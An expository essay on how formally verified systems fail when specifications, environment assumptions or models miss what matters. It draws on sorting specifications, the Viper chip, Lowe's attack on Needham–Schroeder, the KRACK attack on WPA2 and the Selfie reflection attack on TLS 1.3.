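# Verified systems that failed because the specification missed what mattered

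## What a correctness proof establishes and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must do. Engineers have applied the method to operating-system kernels, processors, cryptographic protocols and distributed databases. Because a proof covers every input, it can rule out errors that no practical amount of testing would find. But it shows only that the system meets its specification, and the people who wrote the specification may have left out something that users care about.

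Suppose a programmer wants a routine that puts a list of numbers in ascending order, and specifies only that each element of the output must be less than or equal to the next. The tutorial *Sorting algorithms* contains a function called fake_sort that meets this specification by ignoring its input and returning the empty list. An empty list has no neighboring pair out of order, so Coq (now called Rocq), a program that checks each step of a formal proof, accepts a one-line proof that fake_sort meets the specification. The proof is valid even though the function is useless for sorting. A specification is called weak if, like this one, it also allows behavior the programmer did not want.

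An obvious patch is to require that the output be as long as the input. That gets rid of fake_sort, but not of the loop in the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification*, which fills an array of n cells with the numbers 1 to n, whatever the array held before. The result is in ascending order and has the right length. What the programmer needs is for the output to be a permutation of the input: the same elements, each occurring the same number of times. The count matters, because a condition that compared only which values occur would let a program turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2. Being a permutation is not enough alone either, since a program that hands back the list untouched satisfies it. The repaired specification has both parts:

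for every list l, sort(l) is sorted, and sort(l) is a permutation of l.

The textbook specification of sorting requires the output to be a sorted permutation of the input. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort* uses it for teaching, and *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses it for new research. For lists of numbers, it allows exactly one output for each input. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction on the length of the list. If the input is empty, any two sorted permutations of it are also empty. Otherwise, both begin with the input's smallest element, and removing that element from each leaves two sorted permutations of the same shorter list, which are equal by the induction hypothesis.

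Few specifications are that tight, and this one stops being tight when the elements are records instead of numbers. Two different records can share a key, and then the specification permits either order. Someone who sorts invoices by date and then by customer may expect each customer's invoices to stay in date order. This property, called stability, needs a further clause. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, lists it as an optional third condition and then adds limits on time and memory, which the other conditions do not cover. Software Foundations proves that its insertion sort produces correct output but proves nothing about its speed. The running time grows with the square of the list's length, so sorting a million elements takes about 500 billion comparisons in the worst case.

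Researchers sometimes choose to prove less than full correctness. *Permission-Based Separation Logic for Multithreaded Java Programs* (2014) proves that a mergesort never accesses invalid memory and preserves the length of the list. The paper acknowledges that it does not prove that the program sorts, because that would have required adding mathematical lists to the specification language. A reader who heard only "verified mergesort" would wrongly assume that the proof covers sorting.

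### Preconditions and postconditions

The specification of a single routine usually has a precondition, which states what must hold when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which states what will hold when it finishes. In *Loop invariants* (2012), the precondition for sorting is that the array is non-empty and its indices start at 1, and the postcondition is that the result is sorted and is a permutation of the original array. A proof establishes the postcondition only for runs in which the precondition held.

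Insertion sort has a helper routine that inserts a number into its place in a list, on the precondition that the list is already sorted. If the helper is given the number 2 and the unsorted list 3, 1, it compares 2 with 3, puts 2 in front because it is smaller, and returns 2, 3, 1. The output is out of order, but the theorem about the helper is still true because it covers only sorted lists. If a precondition can never hold, every program meets the specification, which is then called vacuous.

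Preconditions often go unnoticed until someone attempts the proof. In *Sorting algorithms*, the first attempt to prove that the helper keeps a list sorted gets stuck. The program has just found that the new element e is not less than or equal to x, and the proof requires x to be less than or equal to e, which nothing so far guarantees. The tutorial has to add a hypothesis that the comparison is total, meaning that for any two elements at least one is less than or equal to the other. Ordinary floating-point numbers violate this seemingly obvious hypothesis, because the special value NaN ("not a number") is not less than, equal to or greater than anything. The proof attempt exposed the assumption, but whoever calls the routine still has to read it.

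### World, specification and requirement

Nobody wants a sorted list for its own sake. A requirement is what people want to be true in the world once the system is running: that a clerk finds the customer's record, say, or that a lift stops level with the floor. In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how requirements relate to specifications. Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, traces the result from their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" to a condensed version that they published with Carl and Elsa Gunter in 2000. The core of it is one line, which Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula:

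W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the environment assumptions, which are statements about the world outside the system. S is the specification and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from W and S alone.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. The requirement (R) is that the car rise to a floor and stop there. The controller cannot observe the car's position; it can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The specification (S) may therefore mention only those actions and readings. Under it, the controller sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits until the floor's sensor comes on, and switches the motor off. R also depends on two facts about the machinery, which belong to W (E in Jackson's notation). The sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car travels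 another 8 inches after the motor stops. The controller therefore cuts the motor when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car halts a quarter of an inch below it, so R follows from W and S.

The formula omits the program. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, adds it and arrives at four checks: whether the program, on its particular computer, satisfies S; whether S and W together give R; whether we have found all the relevant requirements; and whether we have understood the relevant properties of the world. Easterbrook groups the first two as verification because both are objective and a machine could in principle perform them, though people usually do the second by hand, if at all. Verification has a slightly narrower meaning in what follows. It covers only the first check, showing that a system meets its specification, while validation means checking that the specification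 says what people actually need.

From these checks one can read off the places where a true proof can leave a bad system. There are four.

S may be too weak, so that R does not follow even when the assumptions about the world hold and the program satisfies S. This happens with fake_sort. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) gives an even shorter example, a function named inc that is specified only to take an integer and return an integer. The code subtracts one, and the type checker passes it.

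W may be false. Suppose the lift's brake wears, and the car now travels 12 inches after the motor stops. The controller carries out the same steps, but the car halts 3.75 inches above the floor. Any proof about the software still holds, because the software hasn't changed. Easterbrook describes a door that unlocks for a valid password, on the assumption that authorized people remember their passwords and keep them to themselves. That assumption may hold in an office, but in a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, the same door lets anybody in. For security, the most important part of W is the threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can do. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP* that experts usually call a system "secure" if it withstands an attacker with stated powers, while most other people take the word to cover every possible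 attack.

R may not be what people need. If a programmer specifies "ascending order of character code" for a list of names, a program that meets the requirement perfectly will put Zimmerman before de Vries, because capital letters have lower codes than small ones. No proof can settle whether R is right, and Software Foundations quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis on the reason: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means." The textbook instead recommends writing the specification in two different ways and proving them equivalent. This catches a mistake in writing down a condition, but it will not reveal a condition that nobody thought of. The book's two definitions of "sorted", one about neighboring elements and one about any two positions in the list, are provably equivalent, but both accept the empty list, so a program that discarded every name would satisfy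 them.

Finally, the deployed artifact may not be the one that S and the proof describe. The British Ministry of Defence's radar establishment designed the Viper microprocessor for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control, and its sellers marketed it as a verified chip. Avra Cohn, who carried out the proofs at Cambridge, thought the label needed explaining. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* reports that the top-level specification described how each instruction changes the memory and registers but left out what happens when the chip times out or an operator resets it. Cohn proved that a more detailed model matched this specification. Both models, however, contained the same unexpanded expression for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not establish that Viper adds correctly. A third model did describe the arithmetic, but for practical reasons Cohn did not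 finish comparing it with the specification.

The work also exposed minor errors in the first two models that the chips did not appear to have. The chips were already in production when the Cambridge work on the second model began, and the manufacturers seem to have worked from different design documents. The mismatch was harmless here, but it could equally have hidden a fault that the chips had and the models lacked. Cohn's general point is that one cannot reason in logic about a physical device or a designer's intention. A proof relates two models, and people must use observation and judgment to decide how well each model matches the device or intention it represents.

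The four places are not sharply separated. One contributing cause of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a control panel that showed a valve as shut when it was open. The indicator tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. Jackson counts this as a wrongly implemented requirement, because nobody had defined exactly what "valve shut" meant. It could equally be classed as a false assumption that the current reliably indicates the position. Computer Things acknowledges the same ambiguity in its own categories. The classification affects who is blamed and which document should be corrected, but in either case a proof that the panel met its specification would have succeeded.

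Sources differ on how much harm these gaps cause compared with plain programming errors. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, holds that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." Jackson is more guarded and attributes the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine to fairly straightforward programming errors, which verification is good at removing.

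### The trusted base and the verification boundary

The trusted base is everything that a proof relies on without proving it. Even for a verified sorting routine, this includes the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the operating system, and the processor. In larger systems it also includes ordinary code. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, describes distributed systems in which a thin unproved layer, the shim, connects the proved core to the network and the disk. The verification boundary separates the code that proofs cover from the code that people trust without proof.

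Careful projects publish their trusted base, the parts of the system that the proof assumes work correctly. For seL4, a small operating-system kernel and probably the best-known piece of verified software, Paulson cites the project's own list of assumptions, which covers assembly code, boot code, the machine interface, the hardware, and direct memory access by devices. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein, one of the people behind the proof, who says it rules out 7,500 lines of C, so anyone hunting for a flaw has to look in what remains. The value of a proof seems to be that it confines doubt about a system to a smaller set of assumptions that people can inspect.

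The benefit depends on someone doing the inspecting, which is hard. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" and "bug free", although the project explains in its own FAQ why the proofs don't guarantee this.

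One response, which the MIT notes recommend, is to verify the compiler, the boot code and the shim as well. This shrinks the trusted base, but Paulson doubts that the process would ever end, even with unlimited effort. A hardware model that treats signals as clean zeros and ones leaves out gate delays and overheating, and a more detailed model will leave out something else. On this view, testing is still needed after a complete proof, to check the model.

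### Three grades of evidence

The cases below differ in how strong the evidence was that the system met its specification, and each has a label showing how strong it was.

The highest grade is machine-checked proof, which Murray and van Oorschot define as a mechanized and logically sound deductive argument that establishes properties of a formal model of a system. Such a proof can still be invalid if the checker has a bug, which is very rare, or if the authors carelessly left in a command that makes the checker accept a statement without proof. Such commands are easy to search for.

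Pen-and-paper proof, which other people check by reading the argument, comes below it. According to Computer Things, invalid proofs of this kind are fairly common. Readers may also overlook the same details of the machine that the author overlooked. This happened with published proofs of binary search that treated a computer's integers as unbounded.

The lowest grade is conformance to requirements shown by testing and review, which is weaker because tests only sample behavior. Murray and van Oorschot make this point about fuzzing, or running a program on masses of generated inputs. They say the assurance holds if the deployed program never reaches a state that the fuzzing missed, and that the chance of this is vanishingly small for any non-trivial program. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bug in Amazon's database DynamoDB that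 extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing all missed. It also cites a bug in the sorting algorithms of Python and Java, found by a team using the verification tool KeY.

The aircraft cases and most of the spacecraft cases belong to this lowest grade, since nobody had proved a theorem about the software. They are still relevant to the value of proof, because if the software met its stated requirements, a proof of that would have succeeded and the accident would have happened anyway. This inference is only as reliable as the investigators' finding that the software met those requirements.

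## The Needham–Schroeder protocol and the dishonest participant

An authentication protocol is an exchange of messages that two parties on a network use to confirm each other's identity. Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a well-known one in 1978, with a core of three messages. In 1989 Needham and two colleagues analyzed it with a formal logic and concluded that those three messages achieved their purpose. In 1995 Gavin Lowe, a computer scientist at Oxford, showed how a dishonest user of the network could complete the exchange while impersonating someone else. The two results are compatible because the 1989 analysis assumed that the users were honest.

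The protocol uses public-key encryption. Each user has a public key, which anyone can look up, and a matching secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob has the secret key needed to decrypt it. The protocol also uses nonces, which are random numbers that a party generates for a single run. If Alice sends out a new nonce and gets it back, she knows the reply is not a recording of an older one.

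The full protocol has seven messages. Four of them fetch public keys from a server, and these have a weakness of their own. As Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Maria Sacco pointed out, nothing in the server's answers shows that they are current, so an attacker can replay an old key whose secret counterpart has leaked. Timestamps cure that. Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, sets the problem aside by assuming that Alice and Bob already have each other's keys, which leaves three messages:

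| Message | From | To | Encrypted with | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob | Bob's public key | Na, "Alice" |
| 2 | Bob | Alice | Alice's public key | Na, Nb |
| 3 | Alice | Bob | Bob's public key | Nb |

Na is Alice's nonce and Nb is Bob's. Only Bob can decrypt the first message, so whoever returns Na should be Bob. Likewise, only Alice can decrypt the second, so whoever returns Nb should be Alice.

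### Reasoning about belief

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out to make arguments of this kind precise. Their system, known as BAN logic after their initials, keeps track of what each party is entitled to believe as the messages arrive. Its main expressions are these, where P and Q stand for parties and X for a statement:

- P believes X: P may act as though X is true.
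- P sees X: P has received a message containing X and can read it.
- P said X: P once sent a message containing X, and believed X at the time.
- fresh(X): nobody sent X in a message before the current run of the protocol.

Two rules do most of the work. The message-meaning rule identifies who sent something. It has versions for encryption keys and a version for shared secrets, and the latter matters most here:

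if P believes that Y is a secret known only to P and Q (and perhaps people they trust), and P sees X combined with Y, then P believes that Q said X.

The nonce-verification rule brings the conclusion up to date:

if P believes fresh(X), and P believes that Q said X, then P believes that Q believes X.

This is the only rule that leads from what a party once said to what that party believes now. It works only if the parties believe what they say, and "A Logic of Authentication" states this as an assumption.

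The rules apply to statements, whereas real messages are strings of bits, so the analyst first has to "idealize" each message by writing down what it is supposed to convey. For the first message this is just Na, since Bob cannot tell who sent it. The second becomes the statement that Nb is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, with Na attached as proof of origin. The third states that Na is a secret shared by Alice and Bob, and that Bob believes the same of Nb, with Nb as the proof. The real third message contains only a single number. The justification given for the additions is that Alice would not send the message unless she held those beliefs. Rubin and Honeyman (1993), in *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Authentication Protocols*, quote Woo and Lam's complaint about a "potentially large semantic gap" between a protocol and its idealized version.

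In his side of the proof, Bob starts out believing that Nb is fresh and that only he and Alice know it. When the third message arrives, he concludes by the message-meaning rule that Alice said what is in it. By another rule, a message is fresh if any part of it is, so nonce verification applies, and Bob comes to believe that Alice believes Na is a secret she shares with him. Alice reaches the corresponding belief about Nb from the second message. Burrows and colleagues conclude that the two can then use the nonces as signatures: if Bob receives a message encrypted with his key and containing Na, he may deduce that it came from Alice. The only weakness they report is the old problem of stale public keys.

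This is a pen-and-paper proof by the grades used here. It allows for hostile intruders, but the paper states that "there is no attempt to deal with the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" ("principal" means a party). The proof also does not try to detect the unauthorized release of secrets.

### Nessett's objection

The exclusion of secrecy was criticized first. In 1990 D. M. Nessett published a deliberately insecure protocol, and *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* (Syverson and Cervesato, 2001) works through it line by line. Alice picks a key for talking to Bob and sends it to him encrypted with her *secret* key. Anyone can undo that encryption with her public key, so she has in effect published the new key. Bob replies with a nonce encrypted under the new key. The initial assumptions include Alice's belief that the key is good, and from them the BAN rules derive that Bob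 believes the key is good and that Alice believes he does. Since the key is worthless, Nessett concluded that the logic had a significant flaw, because it deals with who receives a key but doesn't address who must be prevented from learning it.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham replied that they had explicitly considered only honest parties. They argued that Alice cannot both believe that a key is good and publish it, and that the absurd conclusion follows from assuming she can. They conceded that the logic does not expose this inconsistency, but said it is "not beyond the wit of man to notice", as quoted by Rubin and Honeyman.

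The reply was right on the narrow point that no logic protects its users from bad premises. Van Oorschot's *An Alternate Explanation of two BAN-logic "failures"* gave a similar defense against two other supposed counterexamples, tracing one to a violated precondition and the other to an incorrect idealization. But Syverson had already seen in 1991 why this defense was not quite enough. A counterexample has to be obvious to be illustrative, and the danger lies in an argument of the same form whose fault is not obvious. Even Abadi was soon asking what a BAN proof amounted to. *A Semantics for a Logic of Authentication* (Abadi and Tuttle, 1991) describes someone who has a complete formal proof, has found no error in it, and still wonders what has been proven. The paper's reformulated logic drops the assumption that people believe what they send.

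The Needham–Schroeder analysis relies on the kind of premise that worried Nessett. It assumes, before the first message is sent, that Bob believes only he and Alice know Nb, and none of its rules checks whether the messages keep that belief true. People did not notice until 1995 that the messages could make it false.

### Lowe's attack

The attacker, Charlie, has an account on the network and a key pair like everyone else, so other users will open sessions with him. He can also intercept messages, insert new ones and replay encrypted ones he cannot read. He cannot guess nonces or break the encryption.

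This is a version of the Dolev–Yao attacker, named after a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. In Syverson and Cervesato's description, every message between honest parties passes through the attacker, and encryption is a black box. The attacker can produce only messages he has seen, parts of unencrypted messages, combinations of things he has, encryptions of anything he has under any key he has, and the contents of encrypted messages for which he has the decryption key. People call the model symbolic because it treats messages as expressions built from names, nonces and keys, and ignores the bits.

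Lowe's attack interleaves two runs of the protocol. In run 1, Alice legitimately talks to Charlie. In run 2, Charlie talks to Bob while pretending to be Alice.

| Step | Run | From | To | Encrypted with | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Alice | Charlie | Charlie's public key | Na, "Alice" |
| 2 | 2 | Charlie, as Alice | Bob | Bob's public key | Na, "Alice" |
| 3 | 2 | Bob | Alice (Charlie intercepts) | Alice's public key | Na, Nb |
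| 4 | 1 | Charlie | Alice | Alice's public key | Na, Nb |
| 5 | 1 | Alice | Charlie | Charlie's public key | Nb |
| 6 | 2 | Charlie, as Alice | Bob | Bob's public key | Nb |

Charlie decrypts Alice's opening message and re-encrypts its contents for Bob. Charlie cannot read Bob's reply, but it has exactly the form Alice expects from Charlie in run 1, so he forwards it unchanged. Alice finds her own nonce in it, takes Nb for Charlie's nonce, and returns Nb to him as the protocol requires. Charlie can now read Nb and uses it to complete the run with Bob.

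Bob ends up wrongly believing that Alice believes Na is a secret she shares with him. She believes she shares it with Charlie, and she may never have heard of Bob. Bob also assumes that Nb is secret, but Charlie knows it, even though neither Alice nor Bob broke a rule. The nonces were supposed to serve as signatures on later messages, so if Bob is a bank, Lowe points out, Charlie can send him both nonces with a request to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Charlie's.

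Lowe's fix adds the responder's name to the second message, so Bob sends Na, Nb and "Bob". When Charlie forwards this message in step 4, Alice expects Charlie's name, finds Bob's, and stops. The change follows a rule of thumb from a 1994 report by Abadi and Needham, that a message should explicitly name any party whose identity is essential to its meaning.

### Checking by machine

In his 1995 article, Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. He proved it the next year in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, and also showed that a machine could find the attack. He used FDR, a model checker, which exhaustively explores the states a system can reach. FDR takes two descriptions written in CSP, a notation for interacting processes, and checks whether the second allows every sequence of events that the first allows.

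The first description was of a small system with Alice, who opens one conversation, Bob, who answers one, and an attacker. At each moment the attacker may do anything the symbolic model permits, given the nonces he has learned and the encrypted messages he has stored. For the second, Lowe wrote two specifications. One requires that Alice complete a session with Bob only if Bob has been taking part in a run with Alice. The other requires the same with the roles reversed.

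FDR confirmed the first, so Alice is never deceived about Bob. The second failed, and FDR produced a sequence of eight events after which Bob accepts a session with Alice that she never sought. The sequence begins with a request that Alice connect to Charlie and with Alice starting to do so, and the rest is the attack in the table. Such checks typically took less than two minutes. The 1989 analysis could not have produced this result, because a BAN proof derives what the protocol's intended messages justify, while FDR also explores messages an attacker might send instead.

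With Bob's name added, FDR found no attack on the small system. But a real network has many users, each taking part in many runs in either role, and a model checker cannot check every combination. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. Suppose Charlie wants to impersonate Alice to Bob. He must return Nb, which Bob has sent in a message encrypted for Alice. Charlie cannot decrypt it, so somebody has to extract Nb for him, and Lowe shows that the only way is to replay the encrypted part as the second message of another run. Only Alice can decrypt it, so she must be the other party to that run. The message contains Bob's name, so she will accept it only if she thinks she is talking to Bob. In that case Alice is trying to reach Bob, as Bob believes.

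A similar argument shows that two runs are enough for any attempt to impersonate Bob to Alice, and the small system already covers those runs. Several attackers working together can do no more than one, because any attack they make still works if they all have the same name, key and nonce. The result combines a machine-checked search with a pen-and-paper proof.

### What the later proofs leave out

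Lowe's proof has assumptions of its own, which he lists. One is that the encrypted parts of differently numbered messages never look alike, so nobody can mistake a second message for a first. Attacks that exploit such a mistake are called type-flaw attacks because the victim reads data of one type, such as a name, as another, such as a nonce.

The corrected protocol becomes vulnerable if its first message puts the name before the nonce and the programs do not check how long a nonce is. Charlie, posing as Alice, sends Bob the name "Alice" followed by the word "Charlie" where the nonce should be. Bob replies with "Charlie", Nb and "Bob", encrypted for Alice. Charlie sends this reply to Alice as the opening message of a new conversation. She reads it as a message from Charlie with an unusually long nonce, consisting of Nb and "Bob", and returns that nonce encrypted with Charlie's key. Charlie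 extracts Nb and sends it to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe's fix is in place, but his theorem does not apply to this variation. The small system that FDR searched could not have shown this attack in any case, because in that system Alice only opens conversations.

How much this matters depends on the implementation. If every nonce has a fixed length and the programs check it, the trick fails at the first step. In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson criticizes researchers who do not appreciate that a certain type of field will always have the same length in bytes, and recommends that they spend some time in a computer laboratory. But the program has to include the length check, and a proof that assumes messages are distinguishable will not show that the check is missing.

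A second gap is in how the model treats encryption. Under cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages, an attacker can under certain conditions cut an encrypted message into shorter ones that are also validly encrypted. The attacker in Lowe's model cannot do this, and Lowe says the proof is not valid in this case.

Later work narrowed the gap between the symbolic model and actual bit strings. Jacobs and Hasuo (2007) built a BAN-like logic supported by a theorem prover and applied it to the protocol. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, proved the corrected protocol secure against an attacker who may run any number of sessions at once and manipulate the bit strings in any way that is feasible in polynomial time. Their proof requires an encryption scheme that stays secure even if the attacker can get other encrypted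 messages of his choice decrypted, plus small additions such as tags on the encrypted messages. This requirement is natural because Charlie's attack relies on getting Alice to decrypt messages for him. Backes and colleagues also report that a separate proof, published at about the same time, showed that the protocol is not safe if the encryption is secure only against an attacker who can have messages of his choice *encrypted*. So even the corrected protocol's security depends on the encryption scheme, which the symbolic model treats as perfect. Deployed network protocols with sound proofs have since had similar problems.

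### A flaw or a new threat model?

Lowe calls the 1989 analysis "an incorrect proof". Paulson is more forgiving and sees many attacks on protocols as disagreements about working assumptions, with Lowe's as the classic example. The traditional threat model put all the criminals outside the system, but Charlie is an insider, and researchers had only recently recognized the danger of corrupt insiders.

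Paulson has a good case as far as the logic goes. Burrows, Abadi and Needham listed their premises and said in print that their logic did not cover untrustworthy parties. Every step of their derivation is valid, and both its premises and its conclusions are beliefs, which may be false. Lowe's attack cannot begin unless a user opens a session with an attacker.

The argument is weaker as a defense of the protocol. Burrows and colleagues seem to have written the disclaimer with a different situation in mind. Elsewhere in their report, they explain that they do not deal with malice because either party to a conversation could reveal his keys to a third. That is reasonable, since no protocol can stop a dishonest Alice from revealing the secrets Bob shares with her. But in Lowe's attack Alice and Bob are both honest. The attacker is a third user with whom Bob never agreed to talk, and an authentication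 protocol is supposed to keep such people from posing as Alice.

The dishonest participant was also not a new idea in 1995. In a 1993 survey of the field, Rubin and Honeyman describe it as typical to treat the parties as untrusted. Burrows and colleagues had already used a dishonest participant in their analysis of another protocol, part of the X.509 standard. They describe an attacker C who has his own key pair, gets A to open a session with him, and uses A's signed reply to convince B that he is A. One of their remedies is to put B's name into the last message. The attack and remedy are very nearly the same as Lowe's, and they appear in the same paper in which Burrows and colleagues passed the Needham–Schroeder messages.

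The analysts caught the X.509 flaw because their derivation got stuck, which led them to look for an attack. The standard made a timestamp check optional, and because the X.509 nonces are not secret, the analysts could not rely on a premise of secrecy instead. They missed the Needham–Schroeder flaw because the premise that Nb was secret let them complete the derivation, so nothing prompted them to look for an attack.

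"Incorrect proof" is therefore too harsh a description of the Needham–Schroeder analysis. What it proved remained true, but it relied on an environment assumption, that every user is honest, which no open network could be expected to satisfy. The description does fit another part of the paper, which, Paulson notes, wrongly approved a simplification of the Otway–Rees protocol that let an intruder pose as Bob when Bob was absent.

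It is sometimes harder to tell whether an assumption is reasonable. Paulson describes a protocol for signing contracts in which a trusted third party keeps evidence that both sides took part. Gürgens and Rudolph found that Alice can cheat by reusing a session identifier after the third party has erased its records of the first session. A formal model would probably give the third party unlimited storage, so the attack would fail, though it would succeed in a more detailed model that limited storage. In practice the third party would probably keep a full archive offline. Whether Bob could then get his evidence depends on how the parties settle disputes, which the protocol's description may not cover.

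## Network protocols attacked without breaking their security proofs

Cryptographers published security proofs for WPA2 (used for Wi-Fi), TLS 1.3 (web traffic) and close variants of SSH (remote logins). Other researchers later found attacks on all three protocols that the proofs did not cover. Lowe's attack on Needham–Schroeder needed a dishonest user, whom the analysts had excluded, but these attacks need only someone who can intercept and inject network traffic, which is the usual threat model. They exploit ordinary protocol features that the analysts had left out of their models.

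### WPA2 and the reinstalled key

A phone joining a WPA2 network shares a secret with the router, typically one based on the Wi-Fi password. The two use it to agree on a new session key, in an exchange known as the four-way handshake:

| Message | From | Contents | What the receiver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router | Router's random number | Phone picks its own random number and computes the session key |
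| 2 | Phone | Phone's random number, integrity code | Router computes the same session key |
| 3 | Router | Group key for broadcasts (encrypted), integrity code | Phone installs both keys |
| 4 | Phone | Confirmation, integrity code | Router installs the session key |

Both sides compute the session key from the shared secret and the two random numbers, so neither sends it. An integrity code is a checksum that only someone with the key can compute, and it shows that nobody has altered the message.

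Once a device has installed the key, it encrypts each packet with the key and a nonce. This nonce is a counter, which starts at 0 when the device installs the key and goes up by one with each packet. Together, the key and the nonce determine a keystream, a string of random-looking bits that the sender combines with the plaintext by XOR (written ⊕), an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. If a sender uses the same keystream k for two plaintexts p1 and p2, anyone who XORs the two ciphertexts makes k cancel out:

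c1 ⊕ c2 = (p1 ⊕ k) ⊕ (p2 ⊕ k) = p1 ⊕ p2

If the plaintexts p1 = 1010 and p2 = 0110 are each XORed with the same key k = 1101, the ciphertexts are 0111 and 1011. The XOR of the ciphertexts is 1100, which equals p1 ⊕ p2. An eavesdropper who can guess p1, perhaps because it is a standard header, can XOR it with 1100 to get p2 without knowing the key.

In 2005 researchers published a pen-and-paper proof that the WPA2 handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side correctly identifies the other. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read WPA2 traffic anyway, using a key reinstallation attack (KRACK). The attacker sits between the phone and the router and lets the first three messages through. The phone installs the key, sends message 4 and begins to send data. The attacker blocks message 4, so the router sends message 3 again, as the standard requires, and the attacker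 passes it on. The phone then installs the same key a second time, which resets the nonce to 0, so it encrypts its next packets with keystreams it has already used.

The flaw was in the standard itself, so a phone that followed the standard was vulnerable. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) point out in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* that the standard's own diagram of the client's states has an arrow from the finished handshake back to key installation, taken when message 3 arrives.

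Both proved properties still hold during the attack. The attacker does not need the session key, and the phone and the router are each connected to the party they identified. But users want their traffic to stay private, and a secret key guarantees that only if no nonce repeats. If one does, an attacker can decrypt and replay packets under all three of WPA2's encryption schemes, and under one of them, GCMP, can also forge packets in both directions.

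Cremers and colleagues give three reasons, each sufficient on its own, why the 2005 analysis could not have revealed the attack. First, it did not model the properties of the encryption that uses the key. Second, it treated the handshake as a linear sequence of messages, without the transitions that reset counters. Third, it modeled only one counter, the group key's. Its theorem is true of the model but relies on the premise that this counter always increases, which is false for real devices that follow the standard.

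Two later studies suggest different answers to whether the analysts proved the wrong properties or used the wrong model. Both used Tamarin, a tool that searches a symbolic model for either a proof or an attack. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* checked models vulnerable to KRACK against the security properties that the standard demands. The models violated none of them, so the standard's list was too weak. Adding one more property excluded the attack.

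Cremers and colleagues kept the usual secrecy properties and strengthened the attacker instead. In their model, an attacker who obtains two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce learns the key. This overstates the damage for some of the ciphers, but it makes KRACK a violation of key secrecy, which Tamarin can find. Both repairs require the analyst to know that nonce reuse matters. Cryptographers had known that for years, but nobody had put it into a model of WPA2.

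Vanhoef and Piessens had argued only informally that their countermeasures would prevent key reinstallation, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. A year later, in *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) bypassed both. One attack reinstalled the group key by combining handshake messages with messages a device sends when it wakes from power-saving sleep. They concluded that preventing reinstallation was "harder than expected" and called for formal models of the standard.

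The model by Cremers and colleagues covers seven interacting state machines, including those for sleep mode. About 70 lemmas together prove that the keys and the handshake are secure if the client never resets the nonce of an installed key and deletes the group key before going to sleep. The Tamarin prover checks the proofs in about two hours, with some human guidance.

The paper lists the proof's limits. Cremers and colleagues neither proved nor refuted that an attacker can still make a client reinstall a group key and accept old broadcasts again. They also analyzed the standard, not the products built to it. Some Wi-Fi chips had a flaw called Kr00k, which made them keep transmitting data after a client had disconnected. The standard does not allow this, so the flaw exposed the owners of those chips without contradicting the theorem.

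### TLS 1.3 and the reflected client

TLS is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Version 1.3, released in 2018, was the first its designers developed alongside security proofs, some handwritten and others machine-checked. The following year, two researchers found an attack on one of its options.

A server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Two machines can skip this step if they already share a secret, called a pre-shared key, which either comes from an earlier session or reaches them by some other route (an "external" key). When a message passes a check made with the key, the receiver infers that the other holder sent it. If only Alice and Bob have the key, then Alice infers that she is talking to Bob. But Alice has the key too, and Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, exploit this. Their attack works where machines act as both client and server, as proxy servers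 and peer-to-peer programs do:

1. Alice's client sends an opening message intended for Bob, which it authenticates with the shared key.
2. The attacker intercepts the message and sends it back to Alice's machine, where a server is also running.
3. Alice's server checks the message with the same key, accepts it and replies.
4. The attacker sends the reply to Alice's client, which checks it and accepts it as Bob's.

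The attacker keeps reflecting messages for as long as the session lasts. He cannot read them without the key, but Alice's client has now authenticated Bob, whose machine may be switched off. Drucker and Gueron carried out the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. The attack works because TLS does not require messages to state who sent them. One of their three remedies is to mix both parties' identities into every session, much as Lowe added the responder's name to Needham–Schroeder. The others are to use a certificate together with an external key, and to restrict each key to one client and one server.

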